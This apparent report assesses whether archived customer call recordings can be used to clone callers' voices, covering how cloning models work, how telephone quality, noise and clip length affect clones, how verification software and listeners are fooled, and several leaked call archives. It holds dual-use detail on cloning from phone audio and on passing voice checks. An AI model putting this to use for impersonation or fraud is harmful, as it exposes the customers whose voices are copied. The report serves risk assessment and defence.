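# Archived customer call recordings as a source of voices for cloning: judging the risk and reducing it

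## What a call archive contains and how a voice is copied

A call archive is the collection of recorded telephone calls that an organisation, such as a bank, an insurer or a doctor's surgery, stores with data linking each call to a caller, a time and a subject. Companies record calls by the million, often because the law requires it, and keep them for years. These recordings were already sensitive because callers mention things like card numbers, illnesses and debts. Voice cloning, which means making synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, adds a danger that comes from the sound of the voice, whatever the caller says. Cloning software now needs only a few seconds of speech, and an archive holds more than that from nearly everyone who has called.

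Callers have little say over whether their voices end up in a call archive. Google Cloud's *Call recording* describes a call-centre product whose standard recording announcement does not play to people who choose a callback over waiting in the queue. The company has to switch on a separate message for them. When a company asks permission through the menu setting in Google Cloud's *Call recording configuration*, callers must press 1 to stay unrecorded, and pressing any other key, or none, leads to a recording. Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données, found in *Recommandation n° 1/2002* (2002) that banks mostly mentioned recording in the contract or the general terms. In *Question écrite n° 93596*, the French deputy Michel Zumkeller complained to the justice minister that customers have no practical means of refusing.

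### One call on its way into the archive

Many companies rent their telephone system, so the contractor's equipment makes the recordings. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes how its call-centre service does this in *Data handled by Connect Customer*. AWS's servers relay the sound of the call between customer and agent, and copy it if the client company has switched recording on. The service holds the file temporarily, then delivers it to the client's own storage, where the client controls its security. European data protection law calls the company that decides on the recording the controller, and the contractor that handles it on the company's behalf the processor.

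The client also decides whether to record the agent, the customer or both, according to AWS's *Flow block in Connect Customer*. The system can make a separate recording of the customer talking to the automated menu before an agent answers. If the menu transfers the caller to an outside number, that recording continues, so a company can end up storing its customer's conversation with a third party.

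The audio files are small. Google Cloud's format takes 8,000 samples per second, the traditional rate for telephony, and compresses them to 32 kilobits per second. A five-minute call takes up about 1.2 megabytes, and a million such calls take up about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one portable hard drive. The audio sounds duller than a studio recording, and how much that hinders cloning has to be measured.

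A call recording is easier to use for cloning when each speaker has a separate track. Twilio, which sells telephone functions to software developers, used to mix both voices together unless a client asked otherwise. In 2022 it began storing each side of a two-party call on its own track by default, at no extra charge (*Call recordings are now dual-channel by default*). Companies usually want separate tracks for transcription, since software makes fewer mistakes when the voices don't overlap. Separate tracks also save anyone cloning the customer's voice from having to cut out the agent's turns, though doing so is only a nuisance. Companies may not know which kind they have, because Twilio still gives a mixed file to clients who had asked for one, even though the stored version can hold the voices separately.

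The archive often holds a transcript alongside the audio, which software produces during the call or just after it. The same software can blank out sensitive items, such as names or email addresses, in both the text and the sound, but it leaves the rest of the speech, including the voice, unchanged. Under one AWS setting, the client receives both the redacted version and the original, so the archive still holds everything it would have held without redaction.

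Each recording also has a record that ties it to a person. AWS's *Data model for Connect Customer contact records* lists fields that include the caller's telephone number, a customer number that can come from the company's own database, the agent's username, the call's start and end times, and the recording's storage location. The customer database supplies the name and account. Google Cloud's product usually stores the recording in that database, for instance as an attachment to the customer's case. An anonymous voice is of little use to an impostor, but a call archive shows whose voice it is, which number they call from and what business they have with the company.

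### Why companies record

Some recordings exist because of a retention mandate, a legal rule that requires calls to be recorded or recordings to be kept for a stated time. NHS Digital's *Appendix II*, a schedule of how long English health bodies keep their records, sets a related rule. If staff cannot transfer clinical information from a recorded call to the main record, the recording must be kept as part of the health record. Sectors vary a good deal in whether they have such duties and for how long.

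Organisations also commonly record calls by choice. Banks that take orders by telephone want proof of what the customer ordered, though some of the Belgian banks kept their telephone-banking recordings for only fifteen days. The EDPS (2006), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, examined a helpdesk that said it recorded calls to check what a user had said without ringing back, monitor the quality of conversations and train new staff faster. Switch Medical's *Call Recording* (2022), a leaflet for a telephone system sold to doctors' surgeries, promotes recordings as evidence against abusive patients and as a way to answer complaints about staff.

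The same leaflet acknowledges that nearly every recording remains unheard until the system deletes it, by default after three years. The archive's benefit therefore comes from the few calls that somebody later needs, but every recording carries a risk of cloning. A company that is legally required to record has to accept this. A company that records calls to train staff could keep only a sample of calls, or delete them after a month. In practice, one system often serves both purposes, so calls that the law doesn't require a company to keep can easily be kept for as long as those it does.

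### Recording, speaker embedding, voiceprint, reference clip

People use "voice data" to mean several things, and much of the law depends on which of them a company holds. The *Biometric recognition* guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has separate terms for most of them.

| | What it is | Where it comes from | ICO's term |
|---|---|---|---|
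| Recording | The sound of the call, words and voice together | The telephone system | Sample |
| Speaker embedding | A list of numbers, computed from speech, that captures what distinguishes one speaker from others | Software, run on any recording at any time | Feature |
| Voiceprint | A stored template for recognising a person by voice | A company that enrols the person in a recognition system | Template |
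| Reference clip | The short sample of a person's speech from which a cloning model copies the voice | Anyone who cuts it out of a recording | None |

Turning a recording into a speaker embedding takes special software. In an example from the ICO, an employer records a meeting. The recording is personal information because colleagues can tell who is speaking, but it is not yet biometric data. The employer holds biometric data once it buys software that extracts features from each voice and stores them to recognise the speakers later, though the original recording is unchanged.

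Embeddings and voiceprints can consist of the same numbers. As the term is used here, the numbers are a voiceprint if someone has stored them under a person's identity to recognise that person again. Several American statutes use the word "voiceprint" without defining it, so what they cover is less clear-cut than the table. The boundaries in the ICO's scheme are not exact either, because a recognition system can also compare new speech against a plain recording.

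A voiceprint is easy to compute from a recording. Until 20 May 2026, AWS offered Voice ID, a speaker verification feature that used five to ten seconds of speech to check whether callers were who they claimed to be. It stored a compact copy of each customer's enrolment audio alongside the voiceprint so that it could recompute the voiceprint when necessary. A company that deletes its voiceprints but keeps its call recordings can therefore rebuild the voiceprints, and so can anyone who obtains the recordings.

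Any few seconds of the customer talking become a reference clip when somebody feeds them to a cloning model.

### How a model copies the voice

Copying a voice used to take far more audio, as *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes. The earliest systems needed a new database of recordings for every new voice. Around 2018, researchers took networks that others had trained for speaker verification and used their embeddings to steer a speech generator, which could then imitate a new voice from seconds of audio without retraining.

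Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, call this zero-shot cloning, in which the model works from a reference clip alone, with no further training on that person. Few-shot cloning trains the model further on anything from a few seconds to five minutes of the person's speech. Azzuni and El Saddik set the limit at five minutes partly because more is hard to obtain in real life. A call archive can provide more, since ten five-minute calls in which the customer does half the talking yield 25 minutes of speech. It can therefore supply enough speech for few-shot cloning as well.

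ZONOS2, a speech model that the company Zyphra released for anyone to download, shows the zero-shot procedure in detail. As Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS2 Technical Report*, explain, a separate network first reads the reference clip, however long it is, and reduces it to an embedding of 2,048 numbers. These hold more than the voice. They also reflect the background noise, the words spoken, the pauses and the length of the clip. A further calculation shrinks them to 1,024 numbers, written $\hat{e}$. The researchers fitted it on recordings whose speakers they knew, so that it preserves the differences between one person and another and damps the differences between recordings of the same person. The model then computes

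$$h = W\hat{e} + b$$

where $W$ and $b$ are values fixed during training, and puts the result $h$ at the very start of its input, ahead of the text to be spoken. From there it generates the audio piece by piece, and every piece depends on $h$.

The procedure needs the clip only for its first step. Anyone who has the resulting embedding, which is 2,048 numbers or about eight kilobytes, can generate speech in that voice without ever having had the recording. A model of this design works only with embeddings from the network it was trained with. Still, a company that deletes its audio but keeps embeddings may leave its customers' voices open to cloning.

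VALL-E, a model from 2023, uses the clip itself instead of the summary. It converts the clip into a string of codes and treats them as the opening that the new speech should match. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) describes a system that needs no transcript of the clip and can make the copied voice speak another language, so a caller who has only spoken Polish to the bank could be heard in English.

A few seconds of audio may not produce a good copy of every voice. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) reports on voice clones of people with dysarthria, a condition that impairs the muscles used for speech. Each clone was made from a single utterance. The paper started from the open question of whether such clones would preserve what is distinctive about these voices.

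### One named person, or thousands of hours

A call archive can be used to train a general speech model as well as to imitate a voice. Training takes far more audio and raises a different concern. Zyphra trained the predecessor of ZONOS2 on 200,000 hours of speech and ZONOS2 itself on more than six million, drawn from podcasts, audiobooks, recorded conversations and the web. A company that records a million five-minute calls a year gathers about 83,000 hours, so it would pass 200,000 hours in its third year. Those calls are also spontaneous conversation, which audiobooks don't contain.

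A developer can train a voice model without knowing who is speaking. ZONOS2's first training stage required no speaker labels, and variety mattered more than any single voice. Training on customer calls raises the question of whether the company may use them for a purpose its customers never heard of. To imitate a customer, a thief needs to know whose voice it is, but a few seconds of speech are enough. The thief doesn't need the six million hours of training audio, because the developer has already used them to train the model and has published it.

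### Old recordings, new uses

A recording can become easier to clone a voice from without any change to the file. A surgery that recorded a patient in June 2022 under Switch Medical's standard term kept the call until June 2025, and the voice-cloning model VALL-E appeared in between. Someone weighing the risk in 2022 would reasonably have thought about what the patient said rather than their voice. That is even more likely of someone who wrote a rule a decade ago that still keeps audio in storage today. Such archives have leaked, and customers cannot change their voices as they would a password. In Nautilus' *Your Voice Gives Away Valuable Personal Information*, the speech researcher Tom Bäckström warned that recordings of a person's voice could one day be used against them.

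The new risk varies from person to person. *V.O.I.C.E* (Sharma and Dudas, 2026) classifies voice-cloning harms using 569 reported incidents, accounts from people in the United States and online discussions. In its classification, the risk to a person depends partly on how exposed their voice already is. A leaked call adds little risk for a broadcaster, since hours of their clean speech are already public. A retired customer who has never posted a video may have no recordings of their voice except in the files of a bank, an insurer and a surgery, each with a name and telephone number attached.

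## Whether a telephone recording is good enough to clone a voice

A leaked archive endangers that retired customer's voice only if the recordings are good enough to clone, and they probably are. A telephone line removes much of the sound, and poor clips give poorer clones. But when researchers fed noisy clips to the best models, speaker verification software still accepted nearly all the clones as the real person. Experiments that clone a voice from a telephone recording and measure the result are very hard to find, so this judgment relies on related evidence about noise, compression and limited frequency range.

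### From clip to clone

Azzuni and El Saddik divide a speech generator into three parts. A text-analysis module identifies the sounds in the written words. An acoustic model predicts how a voice would make those sounds, including their pitch, length, loudness and timbre. A vocoder turns the prediction into an audio waveform. In zero-shot cloning, the reference clip guides the prediction without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

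In fine-tuning, the training software has the model produce sentences that the person really spoke, then adjusts the model's weights to bring the output closer to the recordings. Developers can adjust the whole model or only part of it. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) describe a light version that their company, PatientDesk AI, sells as part of a Turkish speech service. It keeps the main model fixed and trains a small set of extra weights for each voice on one to five minutes of speech, which takes about two minutes on a single data-centre graphics chip.

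### Measuring the likeness

Researchers usually score a clone by computing one speaker embedding from the clone, $e_c$, and another from a real recording of the person, $e_r$, and comparing the two:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{e_c \cdot e_r}{\lVert e_c \rVert \, \lVert e_r \rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Two real recordings of one person score below 1 because nobody sounds quite the same twice. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) reports an average of 0.66 for 100 pairs of recordings, each pair from one speaker. Half of these pairs scored between 0.57 and 0.76. Pairs from different speakers averaged 0.09.

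On that scale, a clone that scores 0.6 is about as close to its source as another real recording of the same speaker would be. The comparison is rough because studies use different networks to compute the embeddings, so their scores are not directly comparable. Even within one study, Saygili and colleagues warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05.

Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RVCBench*, tested 18 openly available cloning models on clean audiobook recordings. The two best averaged 0.61 for similarity to the real speaker, and a speaker verification program accepted 97% of their clones as that speaker. The two weakest scored below 0.25, and the program rejected more than half of their clones. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) reports that clones made without fine-tuning resembled the speaker about as closely as real recordings do. In the *Alania-2* tests, fine-tuning raised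 the average similarity for four speakers from 0.65 to 0.77.

### How many seconds it takes

Microsoft reported that its VALL-E models of 2023 and 2024 could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Later work has mostly looked at how long a clip can get before extra speech stops helping. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) reports that, in its system, similarity dropped sharply for clips under two seconds and levelled off at four. Jin and colleagues found quick gains up to about eight to twelve seconds, after which only the stronger models kept improving.

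The Turkish system kept improving up to a longer clip length, from 0.56 with a five-second clip to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. It failed with clips longer than that. With a minute of reference audio, its speech was so garbled that a speech recogniser got nearly half of the characters wrong.

One recorded sentence is often enough to clone a voice. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) cloned each participant's voice from one sentence, from 16 sentences and from everything the person had recorded, and all the clones scored above 0.70 on a speaker verification model. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* cloned the voices of eight people with dysarthria from sentences that averaged 7.2 seconds. Most speakers' clones clustered tightly around the real voice, but one speaker's scattered so widely that they came close to other people's.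 An unusual voice therefore gives some protection, but not reliably.

More audio does not always help fine-tuning either. For one speaker, Saygili and colleagues got a similarity of 0.72 after training on 78 seconds of speech, but 0.68 after training on 580 seconds. They suspect that the amount of training audio matters less than whether it comes from the same recording session as the speech used for comparison. A customer who has called a bank for ten years may therefore not be much easier to clone than one who has called twice.

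Take a four-minute call in which the customer speaks for 40% of the time:

$$240 \text{ s} \times 0.4 = 96 \text{ s}, \qquad \frac{96 \text{ s}}{3 \text{ s}} = 32$$

That one call holds 32 times as much speech as a three-second clip. It is enough for three 30-second clips, the longest the Turkish system accepts, and enough to fine-tune that system. If the company kept only the first minute of each call, it would still have 24 seconds of the customer's speech, eight times as much as a three-second clip. Trimming calls therefore protects little, because getting the customer's speech down to three seconds would mean cutting the recording to seven and a half seconds. That would hardly cover the greeting and would be useless as evidence of what the customer ordered.

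### What the telephone takes away

A system that takes 8,000 samples per second can capture frequencies only up to 4,000 Hz, and a traditional telephone line passes a narrower band, from roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz. The line therefore cuts off much of the hiss in an "s" or an "f", which lies above 3,400 Hz, and the basic pitch of most voices, which lies below 300 Hz. In the Turkish system's two stock voices, for example, the basic pitch runs from about 110 to 130 Hz for the man and from 200 to 240 Hz for the woman. People still hear the pitch on the phone because listeners infer it from the overtones.

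Jin and colleagues measured how much this matters to software. They passed finished clones through a simulated telephone channel and compared each utterance with its own filtered version. Similarity fell from 1 to between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the model that had made the clone, while intelligibility stayed above 0.96 out of 1. Lossy compression did far less damage, with similarity between 0.84 and 0.95 at the lowest bit rates tested, 16 to 32 kilobits per second. The narrow band therefore causes the main loss, and storing calls in a better format cannot undo it because the missing sound never reached the recorder.

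These figures show how a phone line affects an existing clone. Someone responsible for an archive would instead want tests that score clones made from telephone-band clips, but such tests are hard to find.

There are two reasons to expect the loss to be moderate. First, many cloning models don't use the highest frequencies even in a studio recording. The Turkish system, for example, reads its reference clip at 16,000 samples per second, so it takes in nothing above 8,000 Hz, and then generates speech at 48,000 samples per second. For this model, a telephone clip lacks only the range between 3,400 and 8,000 Hz and the lowest frequencies. Second, developers also train models on degraded sound. Saygili and colleagues passed more than a fifth of their training clips through a simulated room, microphone, noise and codec.

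A clone can also inherit the limits of its source recording. In *Zero-Shot TTS With Enhanced Audio Prompts* (2026), one model that worked from unprocessed clips produced speech with hardly any energy above 8,000 Hz. A clone made from a phone call may well sound like a phone call. That would be a problem in a podcast, but it wouldn't prevent someone from using the clone for telephone fraud.

### Noise, echo and a second voice

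Customers call from noisy places such as kitchens, cars and stations, and Jin and colleagues tested the effect of such noise directly. They mixed ten kinds of everyday noise into reference clips, 10 decibels quieter than the speech, and ran the clips through their 18 models and four others. The table groups the models by the share of their clones that the verification program accepted as the real speaker, and gives the number of models in each group.

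| Share of clones accepted | Models given clean clips | Models given noisy clips |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 17 | 9 |
| 50% to 89% | 4 | 10 |
| Under 50% | 1 | 3 |

Noise worsened the results of most of the models, and one model's acceptance rate fell from 93% to 4%. But an impostor can choose the model, so the best models matter more than the average. The program accepted 98% of the clones that the two best models made from noisy clips.

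Newer models generally cope better with noisy recordings. *Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) compared several models at three levels of noise. Between the lowest and highest levels, VALL-E's similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.51, while that of the larger of the paper's own models fell from 0.88 to 0.85. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports similarities between 74% and 77% from noisy, echoing and unclear real-world recordings, though it treats these scores as a supporting measure rather than an absolute one. *TTSonic* (2026) also reports better likeness from noisy clips. All three papers present the researchers' own models, so their results call for some caution, but independent results from *RVCBench* also show newer models coping better. A recording that was too noisy for the models of 2023 may therefore be good enough for those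 of 2026.

Some systems still make errors in the words. When the background noise was 12 decibels below the speech, the Turkish system skipped 29% to 49% of the intended speech. Gaps that large would ruin a live conversation, but they are less of an obstacle to someone who has time to retry, since each attempt takes seconds.

A second voice on the recording degrades clones more consistently. Jin and colleagues laid another speaker over the target speaker at four levels of loudness, and every model's clones sounded less natural and less like the target as the second speaker got louder. However, the voices in their test overlapped continuously, while people on the telephone mostly take turns, so even a recording that mixes both sides has stretches where only the customer is talking.

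Speech enhancement software, which removes noise from a recording, restores some of the likeness. In *FireRedTTS* (2024), researchers added noise to 40 clean clips and cloned from them with and without enhancement. When the noise was as loud as the speech, similarity was 28.8% without enhancement and 35.2% with it. With faint noise and no enhancement, similarity was 50.7%, so enhancement recovered a little under a third of the loss from the louder noise. Enhancement slightly lowered similarity on the clips with faint noise.

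In the 2026 study of enhanced clips, the clones also scored higher for sound quality but lower for likeness, presumably because the software removes some of the voice along with the noise. So enhancement does not make a bad recording as useful as a good one. Better models have done more than enhancement to make noisy recordings usable, except when someone has added a protective perturbation, a small change meant to make cloning fail.

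### A clone that only has to work on the telephone

Most of these tests evaluate clones at full audio quality. An impostor who calls a bank has an easier task, because the phone line removes the same frequencies from a clone as from a real voice. The clone therefore doesn't need the frequencies missing from the archived recordings, and a bank employee who knows the customer only by telephone has never heard them either.

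The same reasoning applies to software that checks callers by voice. Amazon's Voice ID, for instance, learned each customer's voice from telephone calls. The loss of similarity in the simulated telephone test came from comparing full-band speech with narrowband speech. If the stored voiceprint, the clone and the live call are all narrowband, that mismatch largely disappears. Tests on studio audio may therefore understate how well a clone made from call recordings would do on a call, though nobody appears to have published figures for this case.

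### What listeners hear

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners. For each judgment, a listener heard two clips of around twelve seconds and said whether they came from the same person. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures, and a commercial system cloned them from interviews and podcasts.

| What the listener compared | Answered "same person" |
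|---|---|
| Two parts of one recording | 91% |
| Two real recordings of one person | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 26% |

A clone was only ten points less convincing than a genuine second recording. Part of the reason is that people match unfamiliar voices badly, and in nearly four out of five judgments the listener had not recognised the speaker. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that people match familiar voices better, so a customer's daughter may be harder to fool than a bank employee. For about a quarter of the clones, however, most listeners thought they were hearing a different person.

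*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* describes a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which the clones did better. Participants matched them to the real speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was artificial about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two studies used different cloning systems, which may explain much of the gap. In a 2022 study cited in the survey, older people were easier to fool than younger ones.

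An employee taking a call rarely has a second recording to compare, so they have to judge whether the caller sounds like a real person, and people are bad at this. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, some in human voices and some in synthetic ones. On average they did worse than chance, often mistaking synthetic voices for human ones and vice versa. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which speech models now imitate.

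Cloned voices still do not always convey the right emotion. Jin and colleagues had an AI model judge how well cloned speech matched the emotion of its script, and the match was worse for scam scripts than for ordinary sentences. A cloned relative begging for money may therefore sound oddly flat, but this weakness matters less when a cloned customer asks to change an address, because that request needs little emotion.

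### What verification software accepts

Speaker verification software compares voices the way researchers do when they score clones. It computes an embedding of each voice and accepts the caller if the similarity is above a threshold. Clones with high similarity scores therefore tend to pass, which is consistent with the acceptance rates of 97% and 98% in *RVCBench*. Journalists have also tried clones on the voice logins of banks and government services.

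Before PatientDesk AI fine-tunes a voice, it asks the owner to read a random sentence aloud and compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. In a test with 13 people, a similarity threshold of 0.45 rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of pairs from different people. That is a good result against human impostors, but the company's zero-shot clones average about 0.65 in its similarity tests, which is above the threshold. The service therefore refuses to generate a sentence while it is in use for a check. This stops customers from passing with PatientDesk's own clones, but not with clones made elsewhere.

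Tang and Groh point out that a bank's voice-verification software would probably accept some clones that listeners would hear as somebody else. Developers train this software to tell one person from another, usually on real speech, so it doesn't necessarily learn to detect synthetic voices.

A company can add a second program that looks for signs of synthesis. How well this works depends on the model that made the clone. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on clones from 18 models and measured the equal error rate, the rate at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common. A rate of 50% is no better than chance. The median across the nine detectors was under 1% for the easiest model to detect and 41% for the hardest, which was also one of the two models that scored highest for likeness. The real and cloned recordings differed in other ways, such as the kind of text spoken,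 which may have affected the results. The study also tested the detectors on full-quality clones, whereas a detector used on phone calls would have much less of the sound to analyze.

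## How call archives have leaked

A recording good enough to clone from endangers a customer only once someone outside the company has it. Outsiders have obtained call archives many times, rarely by breaking in. Usually a company or its contractor had stored the recordings on an internet-connected computer without a password.

### Sweden's 1177 health line

In February 2019 the trade publication Computer Sweden reported that 2.7 million recorded calls to 1177, Sweden's medical advice line, were on an open web server. Lovell, in *Swedish healthcare advice line stored 2.7 million patient phone calls*, traces the discovery to an anonymous tip. According to The Local's *Millions of calls to Swedish healthcare hotline left unprotected online*, the recordings went back to 2013 and totaled 170,000 hours. That is nearly as much speech as Zyphra used to train the predecessor of ZONOS2. Journalists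 who listened to some of the recordings heard callers describe their symptoms and medication and often give their personal identity numbers.

Recordings of calls to a Swedish health line sat on a wrongly configured storage unit, where anyone who knew the unit's IP address could open them. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, took more than two years to work out who was responsible. Its *Investigation of 1177-incident finalized* (2021) describes a chain of four companies. Inera, which runs the health line's joint systems, put calls through to MedHelp, which answered calls from three Swedish regions. At night and at weekends, MedHelp passed calls on to MediCall, a company in Thailand. Voice Integrate Nordic supplied the switchboard and recorded the calls. The exposed recordings were of MediCall's calls, and the storage unit was attached to Voice Integrate's network.

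IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen mot MedHelp AB* sets out the companies' conflicting accounts of how the recordings got there. Voice Integrate said that MedHelp's server had been failing since 2013, that the failures became acute in autumn 2015, and that the files moved to Voice Integrate's unit as a result. Its managers said they learned the files were there when the press reported it. MedHelp replied that its storage had never crashed, that it had never sent Voice Integrate any recordings, and that Voice Integrate was storing the files for MediCall. MediCall told the regulator that Voice Integrate was storing them for MedHelp.

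MedHelp's staff had used the recordings to review calls. To listen, they had to log in to MedHelp's internal network and then to a web application that Voice Integrate had built. Anyone who went straight to the storage unit needed neither login. MedHelp said it had not known this, although its contract with Voice Integrate gave it the right to inspect.

As the healthcare provider, MedHelp was the controller, and hiring contractors did not reduce its responsibility for the recordings. IMY therefore did not have to decide whose account was true.

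The 2.7 million figure counts files, and each call produced three or four files on average. IMY put the number of calls at between 650,000 and 900,000, so the 170,000 hours average 11 to 16 minutes per call. If the files from one call repeated the same audio, the true average would be lower, but still nearly four minutes, enough for a caller to leave well over a minute of speech. MediCall was answering about 600,000 calls a year by 2019, so the server held at most 18 months of calls at that rate. Either MediCall had once handled far fewer calls or the server held only some of its recordings.

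About 57,000 of the exposed files had the caller's telephone number in the file name, according to ITPro's *Swedish Healthcare hotline in potential GDPR snafu after 2.7m sensitive calls exposed*. Anyone who copied those files could match a voice to a number without listening to the recordings.

IMY could not establish when the exposure began. The six years given in press reports is the age of the oldest recordings. Within days, MedHelp said that outsiders had downloaded 55 call files from seven IP addresses. Nine of the files contained personal details that identified the caller, and another 16 contained the caller's telephone number. The journalists may have downloaded some of the 55 themselves. The count also depends on the server's logs, and Lovell's article does not state how far back those went.

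IMY fined MedHelp 12 million kronor, about 1.2 million euros. Eight million of that was for leaving recordings open to everybody, roughly one euro per exposed call. Another three million was for handing patients' data to MediCall, which Swedish health law and its duty of confidentiality did not cover. Half a million was for telling callers too little about how their data was used, and another half million was for not backing up a separate set of recordings held on MedHelp's own servers.

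Voice Integrate had to pay 650,000 kronor for failing to protect the files. The three regions had also told callers too little, and paid a total of one million kronor, half of it from Stockholm. IMY closed its case against Inera AB, the sixth body it had investigated, without a sanction (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen mot Inera AB*, 2021).

### Hello Gym

Almost everything publicly known about the next case comes from Fowler, the security researcher who discovered it. Fowler (2025), in *Gym Communications Platform Exposed 1.6 Million Calls and Voicemails*, reports finding a database of 1,605,345 audio files with neither a password nor encryption. The files were calls and voice messages to gyms in the United States and Canada, apparently from 2020 to 2025. Most of the files Fowler sampled mentioned one of a few large fitness brands.

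Fowler wrote to the head office of one brand. Its privacy team replied that the company did not record audio, but that some of its franchisees, the independent owners of individual gyms, were paying an outside firm to do so. The firm, Hello Gym, is a Minnesota company that sells telephone and sales software to gyms. It closed the database within hours of Fowler's report. Until then, the brand's head office could have truthfully said it had no call archive, even though Hello Gym was storing recordings of its members.

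Members mostly rang about bills, payment details and renewals, and they left their names and numbers. Gym employees gave away more when they rang the internal support desk, giving their name, gym number and personal password before asking for a refund or a change to a member's account. One manager rang a security company to have the alarm switched off for a test and also gave a password. A thief who wanted to repeat such a call would find the password and a sample of the manager's voice in the same file.

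Nobody has established that the recordings were stolen. Fowler did not know how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it, and wrote that finding out would take an internal forensic audit. The title of eSecurity Planet's *1.6 Million Voices Stolen* overstates this evidence.

### Open V

*Your call is being recorded* (Geffen and Cedras, 2026) describes the most recent case. Geffen and Cedras work for GroundUp, a South African news site. On the evening of 4 November 2026, they were using Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, when they found an open folder of more than 9,000 audio files. They needed no password or technical skill, because clicking on a file played it in the browser.

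The recordings the journalists could identify belonged to Edge Financial Group, a medical insurance broker in Gqeberha. Many were calls from Edge's employees to the insurers Discovery and Bonitas. The journalists downloaded a few dozen recordings to identify them and stopped listening when anyone began to discuss medical or financial matters. The oldest dated from 27 July, and the folder seems to have been open for about two months, since 6 September. Databases, usernames, passwords and source code were stored alongside the audio.

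GroundUp traced the server to Open V, an IT company that Edge had hired. Open V advertises cybersecurity among its services. The site went offline about half an hour after the journalists reached an Open V employee. Edge's managing director was angry that a news organisation had noticed the problem before Open V did.

Open V has not accepted responsibility. In a letter that Geffen and Cedras printed, its director, Kuban Chetty, argued that an accessible folder does not show who owned, configured or controlled the system. Chetty also demanded that GroundUp withhold any article naming the company, but did not deny the exposure and asked GroundUp not to present the letter as a finding that none had occurred. The site's quick disappearance suggests that Open V controlled it, but no regulator has yet published a finding on who misconfigured the server.

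### Seven more leaks

A call archive can stay open to the public even after the company responsible has been warned. In late February 2019 the security firm GroupSense told Filialcoop, a Colombian company that makes loans to pensioners, and GM Soluciones, which ran the call-centre telephones, that anyone could open recordings of Filialcoop's customer calls. Neither replied. According to The Parallax's *Colombian loan firm leaks thousands of customer service calls*, the open folder grew from fewer than 43,000 recordings at the time of the warning to more than 54,000 six months later.

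GroupSense's chief executive, Kurtis Minder, also said that the Kelvin Security Team, a group of hackers for hire, had the Filialcoop recordings and had posted the data on a forum where criminals trade. This is the only audio leak described here in which anyone has named criminals who hold the recordings.

The British travel agent Teletext Holidays left recordings of 212,000 calls from the summer of 2016 in open Amazon storage for three years. Verdict, a business news site, found them through a website that searches for such storage. Customers had typed their card numbers on the keypad, which kept the numbers out of the recordings. But the recorder kept running while callers were on hold, so it also captured the voices of people who had never rung the company. Verdict's journalists heard couples privately discussing whether to book, and a mother trying to calm her crying children.

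Motherboard's *One Million Bank Phone Calls Found in Exposed Server* describes a similar case at Bank of Cardiff, a Californian business lender. Somebody began locking the files when Motherboard contacted the bank, but many were still open when the article was published. The bank gave no explanation, and an executive refused to comment when a reporter from KPBS, the San Diego public broadcaster, went to its office.

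The owner of a leaked archive is not always clear. Cameron's *Major leak exposes 400K recorded telemarketing calls, thousands of credit card numbers* reports on a server named after VICI Marketing, a Florida telemarketing firm, but Cameron could not tell from the recordings whether they belonged to that firm or another. SC Magazine's *Telemarketing firm leaks 400K call recordings, some containing payment data* attributes the leak to VICI outright. In one of the calls, which IBTimes UK's *Thousands of credit card details exposed* dates to November 2015, a woman confirms her address and full credit card number.

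Two incidents that often appear in lists of call leaks may have involved no recordings. Comparitech's *350 million customer records exposed online* describes an open database at Broadvoice, an American telephone provider, that contained at least 200,000 voicemail transcripts. Nobody can clone a voice from a transcript, but details such as a caller's medical prescriptions and loan enquiries would help an impostor who had the voice from elsewhere. Resecurity, a security firm, reported the other incident. It said that attackers got into the management dashboard of an unnamed AI call-centre platform in the Middle East and collected 10.2 million conversations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over 10m Conversations Exposed in AI Call Center Hack* does not specify whether these were audio or text, and AI Incident Database's *Alleged AI-Powered Call Center Breach Exposes Over 10 Million Conversations* treats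 the whole event as alleged.

In Red Hot Cyber's *Italian call center companies leave all audio recordings online* (2025), the security firm Paragon Sec describes finding the servers of numerous call centres that sold solar panels, energy and wellness products. The servers ran the free telephone programs Asterisk and Vicidial with no login. This is the least detailed of the cases, as the article names no company and gives no number of files.

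| Holder | Reported | Exposed | Cause | Calls dated | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICI Marketing (ownership uncertain) | January 2017 | About 392,000 recordings | Misconfigured database | At least November 2015 to January 2017 | MacKeeper researchers |
| Bank of Cardiff | August 2019 | Over 1 million recordings | Open Amazon storage | Many from 2015 to 2017 | Independent researcher |
| Filialcoop | August 2019 | Over 54,000 recordings | Open web folder | November 2013 to August 2019 | GroupSense |
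| Teletext Holidays | 2019 | 212,000 recordings | Open Amazon storage | April to August 2016 | Verdict |
| Broadvoice | October 2020 | At least 200,000 voicemail transcripts | Open database | Not stated | Bob Diachenko, for Comparitech |
| AI call-centre platform | October 2024 | 10.2 million conversations, format not stated | Break-in | Not stated | Resecurity |
| Italian call centres | September 2025 | Number not stated | Servers without login | Not stated | Paragon Sec |

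### What the leaks have in common

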